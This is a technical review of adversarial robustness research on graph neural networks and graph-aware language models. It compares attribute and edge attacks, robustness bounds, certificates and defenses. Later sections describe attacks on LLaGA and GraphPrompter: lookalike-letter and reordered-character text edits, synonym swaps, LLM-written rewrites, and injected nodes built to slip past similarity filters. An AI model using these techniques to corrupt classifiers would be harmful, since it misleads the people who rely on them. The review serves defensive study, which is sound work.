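The gap remained in 2026. *TopFeaRe*, a USENIX Security paper by Fan, Chen and colleagues, describes a defense based on both edges and attributes, but it uses the attributes only to decide which edges to delete. The defense scores pairs of nodes, with a weight of 0.7 on the similarity of their attributes and 0.3 on the overlap between their neighborhoods, and removes the edges with the lowest scores. Three of the four attacks tested change a percentage of the edges. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, the defense raised a GCN's accuracy from 56.7% to 79.2%.

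The fourth attack, Nettack, can change words, but it was too weak to test the defenses. Five changes per target lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy on CiteSeer only from 83.4% to 83.0%, probably because every target had more than ten links.

### How to test an attribute defense

Mujkanovic and colleagues want new attribute defenses to be tested against attacks adapted to each defense, as they did for edge defenses. The attacker needs a limit on changes that suits the data, such as a norm for continuous attributes, and a search method that stays within it. If part of the defense blocks gradients, the attacker can replace that part with a smooth substitute while planning the attack, then test the result on the full defense. Against SVD-GCN, for instance, an attacker might favor words that often occur together, because a low-rank approximation tends to keep common patterns.

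They left combined attacks to future work, partly because nobody has settled how to divide a budget between attributes and edges.

Attribute attacks also need a different baseline from edge attacks, because they can change the inputs of a model that ignores edges. For edge attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues use such a model as the baseline, an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own attributes. Edge changes can't affect this network, so once an attack pushes a GNN below the network's accuracy, the user would do better to ignore the edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues use that point to decide how large an attack budget is worth testing.

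This network is more vulnerable to attribute changes than a GNN because it doesn't average over neighbors. In the earlier example, a paper with a score of +1.0 changes class after 11 contrary words if the model uses that paper alone, compared with 41 if it averages over three neighbors. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation instead, which spreads the known labels along the edges. It doesn't use the attributes, so attribute changes can't affect it, but edge changes can. Neither baseline is therefore safe from a combined attack.

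### Average and worst-case robustness

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derive limits on the damage from each kind of change. They measure the size of an attack by

$$d=\min_P\left(\alpha\lVert A-PA'P^\top\rVert_2+\beta\lVert X-PX'\rVert_2\right),$$

where $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered matrices. The matrix $P$ reorders the nodes, so that renumbering them doesn't count as a change. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative cost of edge and attribute changes, but the paper leaves their values open. For attribute attacks, it keeps the edges fixed and sets $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. For edge attacks, it does the reverse.

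For a matrix, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ usually means the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. By that measure, adding one link gives a distance of 1, and so does adding a thousand links if no two of them share a node. Nettack's budget, in contrast, counts each change.

The expected vulnerability of a model $f$ is the probability that a random change within the budget $\varepsilon$ moves its output by more than a threshold $\sigma$:

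$$\Pr\left(\lVert f(A',X')-f(A,X)\rVert>\sigma\right).$$

Abbahaddou and colleagues call a model robust at level $\gamma$ if this probability is at most $\gamma$. Worst-case robustness instead requires that no change within the budget succeeds. If one change in 10,000 fools a model, its expected vulnerability is 0.0001, but an attacker who can find that change will always succeed.

The difference between random and worst-case changes is large when there are many attributes. For a Cora record, which has 1,433 attributes, a random change typically moves a linear model's score only about 1/38 as far as the worst change of the same total length, since 38 is roughly the square root of 1,433. Expected robustness is therefore a sensible measure for accidental noise, but it can make a model look much safer against an attacker than it is.

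Under the usual meaning of worst-case, expected robustness does not imply worst-case robustness at the same level, although Abbahaddou and colleagues state that it does. A model that fails once in 10,000 times is a counterexample. Their formulas for a GCN are still useful in the worst case because they are derived by bounding how far a change of a given size can move the output.

### The bounds for attributes and edges

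For a GCN with $L$ layers and weight matrices $W^{(i)}$, one of the bounds for attribute changes is

$$\gamma_X=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\hat{w}_G\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_\infty.$$

The product limits how much the layers can enlarge a change. The factor $\hat{w}_G$ depends on the graph. Each node has a total, found by multiplying the GCN's averaging weights along each walk of $L-1$ steps from that node and adding the results. The factor is the largest of these totals. A second version of the bound uses a different norm and adds the totals for all nodes.

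The bound for edge changes is

$$\gamma_A=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert X\rVert_2\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2\left(1+L\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2\right).$$

The bound for edge attacks depends on the whole attribute matrix $X$, because a new edge brings existing attributes into the average. Larger graphs tend to have a larger $\lVert X\rVert_2$ and so a weaker guarantee. Because $\gamma$ limits a probability, either bound is useless once it exceeds 1.

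Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude from $\hat{w}_G$ that attribute attacks are stronger in dense graphs, where an edited attribute has more routes to other nodes. Within two steps, an edit can reach at most nine other nodes if every node has three links, and at most 900 if every node has 30.

But a GCN also gives each neighbor less weight as the number of links grows. If every node has $d$ links, each neighbor gets a weight of $1/d$ (without self-links, as in the paper's formula), and the weights of the walks from any node add up to exactly 1, whatever $d$ is. Attribute changes travel further in a dense graph, but they have less effect on each node they reach. The total rises when links are unevenly distributed. For example, in a two-layer model, a node with 16 neighbors that have no other links has a total of 4.

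Comparing $\gamma_X$ with $\gamma_A$ doesn't show which attack is stronger, because both are upper bounds and the most damage an attack can actually do may be lower. If the bounds were 5 for attributes and 10 for edges, the true maximums could still be 4 and 1.

The bounds also use different norms to measure the output. Suppose an attack raises one class's score by 0.1 at each of 100 nodes. The $\infty$-norm, which is the largest total change in scores at any single node, is 0.1, while the spectral norm is 1. The bounds also define $\varepsilon$ differently, as an amount of attribute change in one and an amount of edge change in the other, so attacks with the same $\varepsilon$ don't necessarily take the same effort.

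### GCORN

Abbahaddou and colleagues use the attribute bound to design a defense, the Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN). It keeps the norms of the weight matrices low by making each matrix nearly orthonormal, so that no direction in the data gets stretched more than another. In its simplest form, the method repeats the step

$$\hat{W}_{k+1}=\hat{W}_k\left(I+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(I-\hat{W}_k^\top\hat{W}_k\right)\right),$$

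which pushes every stretching factor toward 1. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The model does this in every forward pass during training. The cost of this step depends on the size of the weight matrices, so it doesn't grow with the graph.

The table gives accuracy in percent after attribute attacks. The noise attack adds random numbers to the attributes, here at the higher of two levels. PGD follows the model's gradients, and Nettack attacks 40 selected targets.

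| Dataset | Noise, GCN | Noise, GCORN | PGD, GCN | PGD, GCORN | Nettack, GCN | Nettack, GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.7 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.3 |
| CiteSeer | 38.2 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 65.6 | 55.8 | 77.5 |
| PubMed | 60.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Arxiv | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |

Across five datasets and both noise levels, GCORN was the most accurate of six models in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the gain seems to come from orthonormal weights in general. Parseval regularization, an older method from image recognition that also encourages them, reached 68.6% on Cora under PGD, compared with 71.1% for GCORN and 54.1% for the GCN.

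The PGD test was probably too easy. A gradient-based attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size, yet the noise in the table hurt the undefended GCN more than PGD did on all five datasets, so PGD must have had a smaller budget or poor settings. A stronger attack tuned against GCORN might reveal weaknesses that this test missed.

GCORN also helped against edge attacks, with the best accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons with other defenses. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges in CiteSeer, accuracy was 73.7% with GCORN and 63.2% with a GCN. On PubMed, GCORN's accuracy was 71.8%, well below the 84.8% of GNNGuard, a defense that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

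In the same experiments, PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 54.1% by changing attributes but only to 76.7% by changing edges. Attribute attacks therefore seem stronger than edge attacks, but the perturbation rates, 15% for attributes and 10% for edges, are not directly comparable. Abbahaddou and colleagues also note that PGD suits continuous attributes much better than edges.

### Training against the worst change

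A low bound doesn't by itself make a model robust. Mafi and colleagues point out that halving all of a linear GCN's weights halves the effect of an attack but also halves every margin, so the same attacks still succeed. A defense that only penalizes large weights can therefore lower $\gamma$ without protecting any nodes. GCORN partly avoids this because it fixes the scale of the weights and evens out how much they stretch different directions, but the evidence for its robustness still has to come from the experiments.

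The defense proposed by Mafi and colleagues limits how much the output moves. The defense, SepAT, uses their formula for the most damaging attribute change to a linear GCN, so it can calculate this change at each training step instead of searching for it. It adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_u\sum_{s=\pm1}\lVert f(A,X+s\Delta X^*)_u-f(A,X)_u\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\Delta X^*$ is the calculated change and $u$ runs over the labeled nodes. The penalty covers both signs because ReLU can respond differently to an increase and a decrease.

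The table shows accuracy in percent. The attack has a total Frobenius norm of 10.

| Dataset | Clean, GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

Even with the defense, the model misclassified more than half the papers. On PubMed, the model gained 2 points under attack and lost 2.2 on clean data. The test uses the same attack that SepAT trains against, and Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try adaptive attacks in other directions.

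Switching to another kind of GNN gives little protection when attributes are continuous. On Cora-ML, an attack planned on a GCN also lowered the accuracy of four other models, and their drops were 97.5% to 101.6% as large as the GCN's. On graphs with binary attributes, the other models' drops were only 21% to 69% as large.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change within stated limits can alter a model's prediction for a particular node. It gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, if a certificate covers up to four word changes and an attack succeeds with nine, the smallest successful attack needs between five and nine changes.

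Robustness to attribute changes is easier to certify than robustness to edge changes, because attribute changes don't alter the GCN's averaging weights. In the earlier example, the average score of a paper and its three neighbors is +1.0. If a single word change can shift any paper's score by at most 0.9, it can lower the average by at most 0.225. Four changes therefore leave the average at 0.1 or higher, so the prediction stays the same. Edge changes do alter the weights, so their effects can't simply be added up this way.

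ReLU complicates the calculation. Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 certificate, which assumes limits on the changes per node and in total, replaces each ReLU with a range of possible outputs that is easier to analyze. For instance, if a unit's input can vary from −1 to 2, the method allows any output from 0 to 0.67 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. If the margin stays positive for all allowed outputs, the node is safe. If it doesn't, the node may still be safe, because the allowed outputs include some that the model can't produce. The paper also gives a way to train the model so that more nodes pass.

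*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which works with any model and covers changes to both word attributes and edges. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of the data and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original model.

For example, suppose that the noise only deletes entries, each with probability 0.6, and that 99% of the noisy copies give the right class. If an attacker deletes seven entries, a noisy copy of the original data would also have lost all seven with probability $0.6^7$, or 0.028. Such copies look the same as noisy copies of the attacked data. At most 1% of the original copies are wrong, so at most 0.01/0.028, or 36%, of the attacked copies can be wrong, and the right class still wins. With eight deletions, the limit rises to 60%, which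 is above half, so the proof fails.

Additions are harder to certify with this noise. If the attacker adds one entry, the noise removes it 60% of the time, so the right class keeps at least 59% of the vote. With two added entries, that minimum falls to 36%, so the certificate covers seven deletions but only one addition. It can cover more additions only if the noise also adds entries.

The calculation is the same for words and links, so the certified numbers are equal at the same noise and confidence levels. But the same number of deletions can remove a much larger share of a paper's links than of its words. A Cora paper has about 19 words and four links on average, so deleting seven words leaves most of the words intact, while deleting seven links could remove all of the paper's links and several of its neighbors'.

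Models also tolerate more of the noise needed to certify additions when it is applied to words rather than links. If the noise adds each missing entry with probability 0.01, a typical Cora paper gains about 14 false words, which almost doubles its word count, but 27 false links, nearly seven times its real number. A model can hardly stay confident with that many false links, so the noise has to add links much more rarely, and the certificate will usually cover fewer added links than added words. This fits the attack results, in which a single added link was often enough to change a prediction.

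Abbahaddou and colleagues applied the same smoothing method to attribute changes on Cora. GCORN had a higher certified accuracy than the GCN at every number of additions and deletions they tried, meaning that more of its predictions were both correct and certified.

These certificates measure an attack by the number of entries it changes, but an attacker who controls an account can rewrite all of its attributes. Scholten and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, certify against this stronger attacker by randomly deleting edges and hiding nodes' attributes, so that the attacker's nodes often have no influence on the target. Suppose an attacker's node can reach the target through only one edge, which is kept with probability 0.4, and the node's attributes stay visible with probability 0.5. The attacker then affects 20% of the randomized copies. If the right class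 had 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 60%, whatever the attacker writes. Two such nodes would affect 36% of the copies, which could leave the right class with 44%, less than a majority.

### Noise in community detection

Random damage to the data is a weaker test than an attack, but it allows another comparison of attributes and edges. In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) tested six GNNs on community detection, which means finding groups of closely linked nodes. They damaged attributes and edges in separate experiments, with no shared budget, and scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they recovered the groups. They also ran Nettack and Metattack, but did not separate attribute changes from edge changes in those tests.

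On artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, they concluded that shifting the attributes caused the largest drops, but this result comes mostly from averaging similar total losses over fewer steps. The GCN's score fell by an average of 13.8% per step when they shifted the attributes and 8.2% per step when they deleted edges at random. The attribute test had four steps and the edge test about seven, so the drops add up to roughly 55% and 57%. The two totals differ by about two points or less for five of the six models.

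On Cora, neither kind of damage was consistently more harmful. At the highest levels, shifting the attributes lowered the GCN's score by 74%, and deleting the edges of the most central nodes lowered it by 70%. For GAT, the figures were 76% and 82%.

It is also unclear how many edges Goel and colleagues removed. They describe removing the edges of up to 70% of the nodes while keeping the graph connected, which is impossible if those nodes lose all their edges. They only deleted edges, although adding edges is usually a much stronger attack.

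The study's clearest result is that increasing the spread of the attribute noise did far less damage than shifting its average, at 3.4% per step for the GCN. This is because the network averages over neighbors, so independent errors largely cancel out. With 25 links per node, as in these graphs, the average has only about a fifth of the error of a single node. But if every node's attributes shift in the same direction, the average shifts by the full amount. Averaging therefore protects a GNN well against scattered errors but gives little protection against an attacker who can change many records in the same way.

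## Graphs with text attributes and the language models that read them

In the 2018 experiments, a paper's attributes were a row of zeros and ones. Many newer datasets keep the title and abstract as text, and researchers call such a network a text-attributed graph. A language model either turns each text into an embedding for a GNN or reads the text directly, along with a description of the node's neighbors.

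An attribute attack on such a graph edits a passage, and the number of changed vector entries no longer measures the size of the edit. Replacing one word with a synonym slightly shifts nearly all of the hundreds of numbers in an embedding, while replacing the whole abstract shifts the same numbers a lot, so a count of changed entries would treat the two edits alike. Researchers instead limit the number of edited characters or rewritten texts. The second limit can allow much larger edits, because an attacker with a budget of one text may change every word in it.

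### How LLaGA and GraphPrompter take in a graph

Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attacked two models that feed a graph to a language model. Training adjusts only the parts that prepare the graph, not the language model itself. These parts include a projector, a small network that converts embeddings into inputs the language model can use.

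LLaGA represents a node's neighborhood as a fixed sequence of 111 positions. The target node comes first, followed by ten slots for its neighbors and then ten slots for the neighbors of each of those. Placeholders fill any slots without a node, so a Cora paper with four neighbors has placeholders in six of the ten slots for its direct neighbors.

GraphPrompter runs a graph attention network over a node's neighborhood and gives the output to the language model along with the node's own text. If an attacker changes a link, the language model still receives the correct text. In LLaGA, the same change alters the sequence given to the language model. One new neighbor can take up 11 positions in that sequence, one for itself and ten for nodes linked to it.

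### Edits that a reader cannot see

For the edge attacks, Olatunji and colleagues used Nettack and Metattack to change 10% of the edges. In Cora that is about 543 changes, or one for every five papers.

Two attacks on node text leave it looking unchanged. One replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The other stores the letters in the wrong order and adds control characters that make them display correctly. Both attacks search, without using the classifier, for the edits that most disrupt an English-to-French translation of the text, on the theory that these edits will also corrupt the classifier's input. The edits are limited to 10% of the average text length.

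The table gives accuracy in percent after attacks at test time.

| Attack | LLaGA, CiteSeer | LLaGA, PubMed | GraphPrompter, CiteSeer | GraphPrompter, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Edges (Metattack) | 50 | 73 | 56 | 77 |
| Lookalike letters | 32 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| Reordered letters | 20 | 28 | 27 | 42 |
| Edges and text | 10 | 12 | 13 | 19 |

Text edits did more damage than edge changes to both models, but the budgets were more generous for text. If one letter in ten changes at random, about 41% of five-letter words contain a changed letter. The budget also limits only how much of each text can change, not how many texts can be edited. The combined attack had the full edge budget and used both kinds of text edit, so its lead doesn't show that mixing is the best use of a fixed budget. The stronger text attack uses characters that reverse the direction of text,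 which English abstracts rarely need, so a simple filter could flag it.

LLaGA was also surprisingly sensitive to edge changes at test time. Changing 10% of Cora's links cut its accuracy from 89% to 44%, while retraining on the altered graph left it at 79%. In Zügner and Günnemann's own test of Metattack, changing a quarter of Cora-ML's links barely affected a GCN trained on the clean graph. LLaGA's fixed sequence may magnify each change, and retraining lets the projector adapt.

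Olatunji and colleagues also exploited the placeholders. They linked targets to well-connected nodes more than two links away, so that these nodes filled the empty slots. Accuracy fell to 30% on Cora and 24% on CiteSeer, but only to 76% on PubMed. They call this node injection, but the attacker writes no new text, so it is closer to a structure attack.

PubMed may hold up better under attack because its abstracts are enough on their own to classify its papers. In *Intruding with Words*, a language model given no labeled examples classified 89.8% of PubMed papers correctly with or without their neighbors' texts. On Cora, it scored 78.6% with the neighbors' texts and 67.9% without them. Another suggested explanation is that PubMed is large and sparse, but this is less likely because a PubMed paper has about 4.5 links on average, slightly more than a Cora paper.

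### Replacing words with synonyms

*TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaGA and GraphPrompter against attacks on text and edges. The text attacks try to preserve the meaning by replacing a few words with similar ones, and they keep the version closest to the original that still changes the prediction. The edge attacks are Nettack and PRBCD, a gradient method that scales to large graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent under the most damaging attack of each kind. Products is a network of Amazon products.

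| Dataset | LLaGA, clean | LLaGA, text | LLaGA, edges | GraphPrompter, clean | GraphPrompter, text | GraphPrompter, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 60.5 |
| PubMed | 89.0 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 94.4 | 72.2 | 94.1 |
| Products | 73.1 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 77.8 |
| Arxiv | 73.2 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 69.6 |

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that text attacks are the most effective across models. That is true of GraphPrompter, but LLaGA's performance fell more under edge attacks on three of the four datasets. The edge attacks were at a disadvantage because they were planned on a GCN and then transferred, while the text attacks could query the model under attack and keep trying until its answer changed.

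The study gives no numerical limit on words or edges, so it can't show how many synonym swaps equal one edge change. It does show that LLaGA's weakness to text attacks in the other study isn't a fixed property of the model. Nettack could also make more changes here, because it produced a separate altered graph for each target, while Olatunji and colleagues combined its changes in one graph under a single limit. On PubMed, LLaGA scored 57% under Nettack in this study and 84% in theirs.

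Results for a third model, GraphTranslator, are less informative. It classified only 24.5% of Cora papers correctly before any attack, so neither kind of attack could lower its accuracy much.

### Rewriting whole passages

Two larger benchmarks replace entire texts. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, compared ordinary GNNs, GNNs with defenses and language models on ten datasets. In their main test-time experiments, they changed 20% of the edges or had a language model replace the texts of 40% of the test nodes. They chose strong attacks because, under weak ones, models mostly rank by their accuracy on clean data.

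The models tested showed a trade-off between resisting edge changes and resisting text changes. GCNs, GATs and LLaGA were vulnerable to edge changes but fairly stable when texts changed. Two language models that rely more on the node's own text, GraphGPT and a fine-tuned model called SFT-neighbor, resisted edge changes but did badly when texts changed. GNNs designed to resist edge attacks tended to lose that advantage under text attacks.

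The pattern also depended on the data. Edge attacks hurt even the more resistant models on networks of computer and photography products, where neighbors add a lot of information, but did little harm to them on PubMed, where neighbors add little.

*ZeroGAR*, from September 2026, tests models on graphs they were not trained on. Its edge attack may change one to 30 edges per target, depending on the dataset. Its text attack uses the language model Qwen3.6-27B to rewrite 10%, 20% or 40% of the test texts, keeping each fluent and about the same length. The table shows what percentage of its clean accuracy each model lost on Cora. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 read the texts directly, while GraphCLIP and G2P2 use GNN-style predictors.

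| Model | 10% of texts | 20% of texts | 40% of texts | Five edges per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8.4 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 39.0 | 9.2 |
| GraphCLIP | 5.3 | 12.0 | 23.1 | 30.1 |
| G2P2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

For the two models that read the text, the drop in accuracy nearly equals the share of texts rewritten. These models misclassified almost every rewritten paper that they had classified correctly before. The edge attack looks weaker by comparison, even though it could target every test paper.

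The same arithmetic weakens the benchmark's ranking for GNN-based predictors, which lost 8.28% of their accuracy to text changes and 18.37% to edge changes. Averaged over the three text budgets, the attacker could rewrite only 23.3% of the test nodes. If all the damage had fallen on rewritten nodes, those nodes would have lost about 35% of their accuracy, well above the loss from edge changes. Some of the damage probably fell on their neighbors, so 35% is too high, but the ranking clearly depends on how many texts the attacker may rewrite.

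The next table brings together the test-time results by type of model.

| Study | Models | Edge budget | Text budget | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZeroGAR* | GNN-based predictors | 1 to 30 per target | 10% to 40% of test texts | Edges |
| *ZeroGAR* | Language models | 1 to 30 per target | 10% to 40% of test texts | Text |
| Lei and colleagues | GCN, GAT, LLaGA | 20% of edges | 40% of test texts | Edges |
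| Lei and colleagues | SFT-neighbor, GraphGPT | 20% of edges | 40% of test texts | Text |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | LLaGA | No number given | Synonyms, no number given | Edges on three of four datasets |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | GraphPrompter | No number given | Synonyms, no number given | Text |
| Olatunji and colleagues | LLaGA, GraphPrompter | 10% of edges | 10% of text length | Text |

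### Why the order reverses

How much weight a model gives to a node's own text explains much of the difference in how vulnerable models are to edge and text attacks. A language model that reads the target node's abstract can largely ignore a misleading neighbor. If the abstract itself is misleading, though, the language model lacks the protection a GCN gets from averaging the node's features with those of its neighbors.

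Stronger language models seem to rely more on the text and less on the edges. In *ZeroGAR*, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and G1 lost almost nothing on average to edge attacks and more than 22% to text attacks. The older Vicuna-7B lost 13.06% to edge attacks and 16.09% to text attacks. Olatunji and colleagues found that swapping Vicuna for Llama 2 made little difference, but those two models are closely related and similar in strength.

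Some of the apparent resistance to edge attacks has simpler causes. *ZeroGAR* chooses its edge changes using a GCN, and other changes might mislead a language model more. Its averages also include cases where accuracy rose under attack. Qwen3's accuracy on the two-class Instagram dataset, for example, rose from 46%, which is below chance, to 53%. LLaGA scored 14.8% on Cora before any attack, about the same as guessing at random among seven topics, so its apparent robustness there does not contradict its weakness to edge attacks when it is trained on the graph.

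The size of the edit matters just as much. When attackers could only swap a few words for synonyms, leaving most of a text intact, attacks on edges usually harmed LLaGA more than attacks on text. An attacker who is limited only in the number of texts can change every word in each one, much like the attacker in Scholten and colleagues' certificates, who controls a few nodes completely.

A complete rewrite may also change the correct label. *ZeroGAR*'s attacker asks for a text that moves the paper away from its predicted class and from the classes common among its neighbors. If an abstract about neural networks becomes one about genetic algorithms, a model that predicts "genetic algorithms" is correct, but the benchmark counts an error. A GNN that keeps the original label may do so only because it gives the new text too little weight. Gosch and colleagues also objected that large edge budgets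 can change the correct label.

That objection doesn't apply to lookalike letters, and it applies much less to synonyms. Both caused large losses while leaving a human reader with roughly the same paper, so they are better evidence of a real weakness than the rewrites, even though the rewrites sometimes did more damage.

### When the attacker has to write the new node

An attacker who injects a node into a text-attributed graph must write its text, and attacks designed as embeddings lose much of their strength when software converts them to text. In *Intruding with Words*, the converted text caused at most about 38% of the embeddings' accuracy loss on Cora and about 59% on PubMed, where a GCN's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 58.6% with the text and to 38.3% with the embeddings. The text was also incoherent, so a human reader would easily spot it.

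Asking a language model for a misleading paper produced readable text but a weak attack. The model was told to write a paper unlike its neighbors, one on an unrelated subject such as sports, or one that mixed every topic in the dataset. On Cora, the strongest of these attacks lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 80.8%.

Giving the language model a list of words to include preserved most of the attack's strength, but the result depended on how the defender encoded the text. When the defender's GCN used word presence as input, one version of the attack cut accuracy from 86.5% to 47.8%. When the defender encoded the same texts with a language model, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 78.0%, about a quarter as much.

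Hiding the new node from a similarity filter costs the attacker few words. Suppose the target contains $k$ words from the vocabulary, the new text may contain $m$, and the filter requires a cosine similarity of at least $c$. The new text can then include up to

$$b=m-c\sqrt{mk}$$

words that the target lacks, rounded down. An average Cora text contains about 30 of the 500 words in the study's vocabulary. With $k=m=30$ and a threshold of 0.1, three shared words are enough, which leaves 27 for the attack. Checking which words have appeared together wouldn't help much either, because at least 97% of all word pairs in this vocabulary already occur together somewhere in each dataset.

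A language model that reads the target's own text is harder to attack with injected nodes, since they can't change that text. Against the strongest word-list attack on Cora, the language model's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.8%, still above the 67.9% it reached by ignoring neighbors. *ZeroGAR* found the same pattern with its own version of the attack. Average losses were 19.22% for GNN-based predictors, 7.01% for language models that receive the graph as special tokens, and 0.69% for those that receive it as a written description.

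### Defending both the text and the links

In Lei and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard with a modern text encoder was among the best defenses against test-time edge attacks, but it was much more vulnerable to text attacks because it uses text similarity to assess links. Neither GNNGuard nor the Jaccard defense helped consistently on *ZeroGAR*'s unseen graphs, perhaps because a similarity threshold that suits one graph doesn't suit another.

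Training on attacked data gave mixed results. When Zhang, Sheng and colleagues added successful text attacks to the training data, accuracy on attacked Cora papers rose from 46.7% to 67.9% for LLaGA and from 41.5% to 49.8% for GraphPrompter. Similar training against small changes to the graph inputs lowered LLaGA's accuracy under Nettack from 50.0% to 47.6% with one training method and to 36.5% with another.

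Olatunji and colleagues propose a defense in which GPT-4 Turbo repairs suspicious text and a second step then removes suspicious links. Their main defense results are for Metattack, which changes only edges, so these results are weak evidence that the text repair works.

SFT-auto, the defense that Lei and colleagues built for their benchmark, trains a language model to recognize replaced texts as an extra class. If the model flags a node's text, it classifies the node from its neighbors alone. If the text looks genuine but has a cosine similarity below 0.5 to more than half of the node's neighbors, the method keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbors. SFT-auto balanced robustness to text attacks and edge attacks better than the other models. A version with a GCN in place of the language model was far worse at detecting replaced texts.

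SFT-auto is trained on examples in which a node's whole text is replaced with one from another class. The benchmark's main text attack also replaces whole texts, so good results against it don't show that the detector would catch an attack that only swaps a few words for synonyms. The recovery step also needs either the node's text or its neighborhood to be reliable, and an attacker who changes both the text and the links leaves it with neither.
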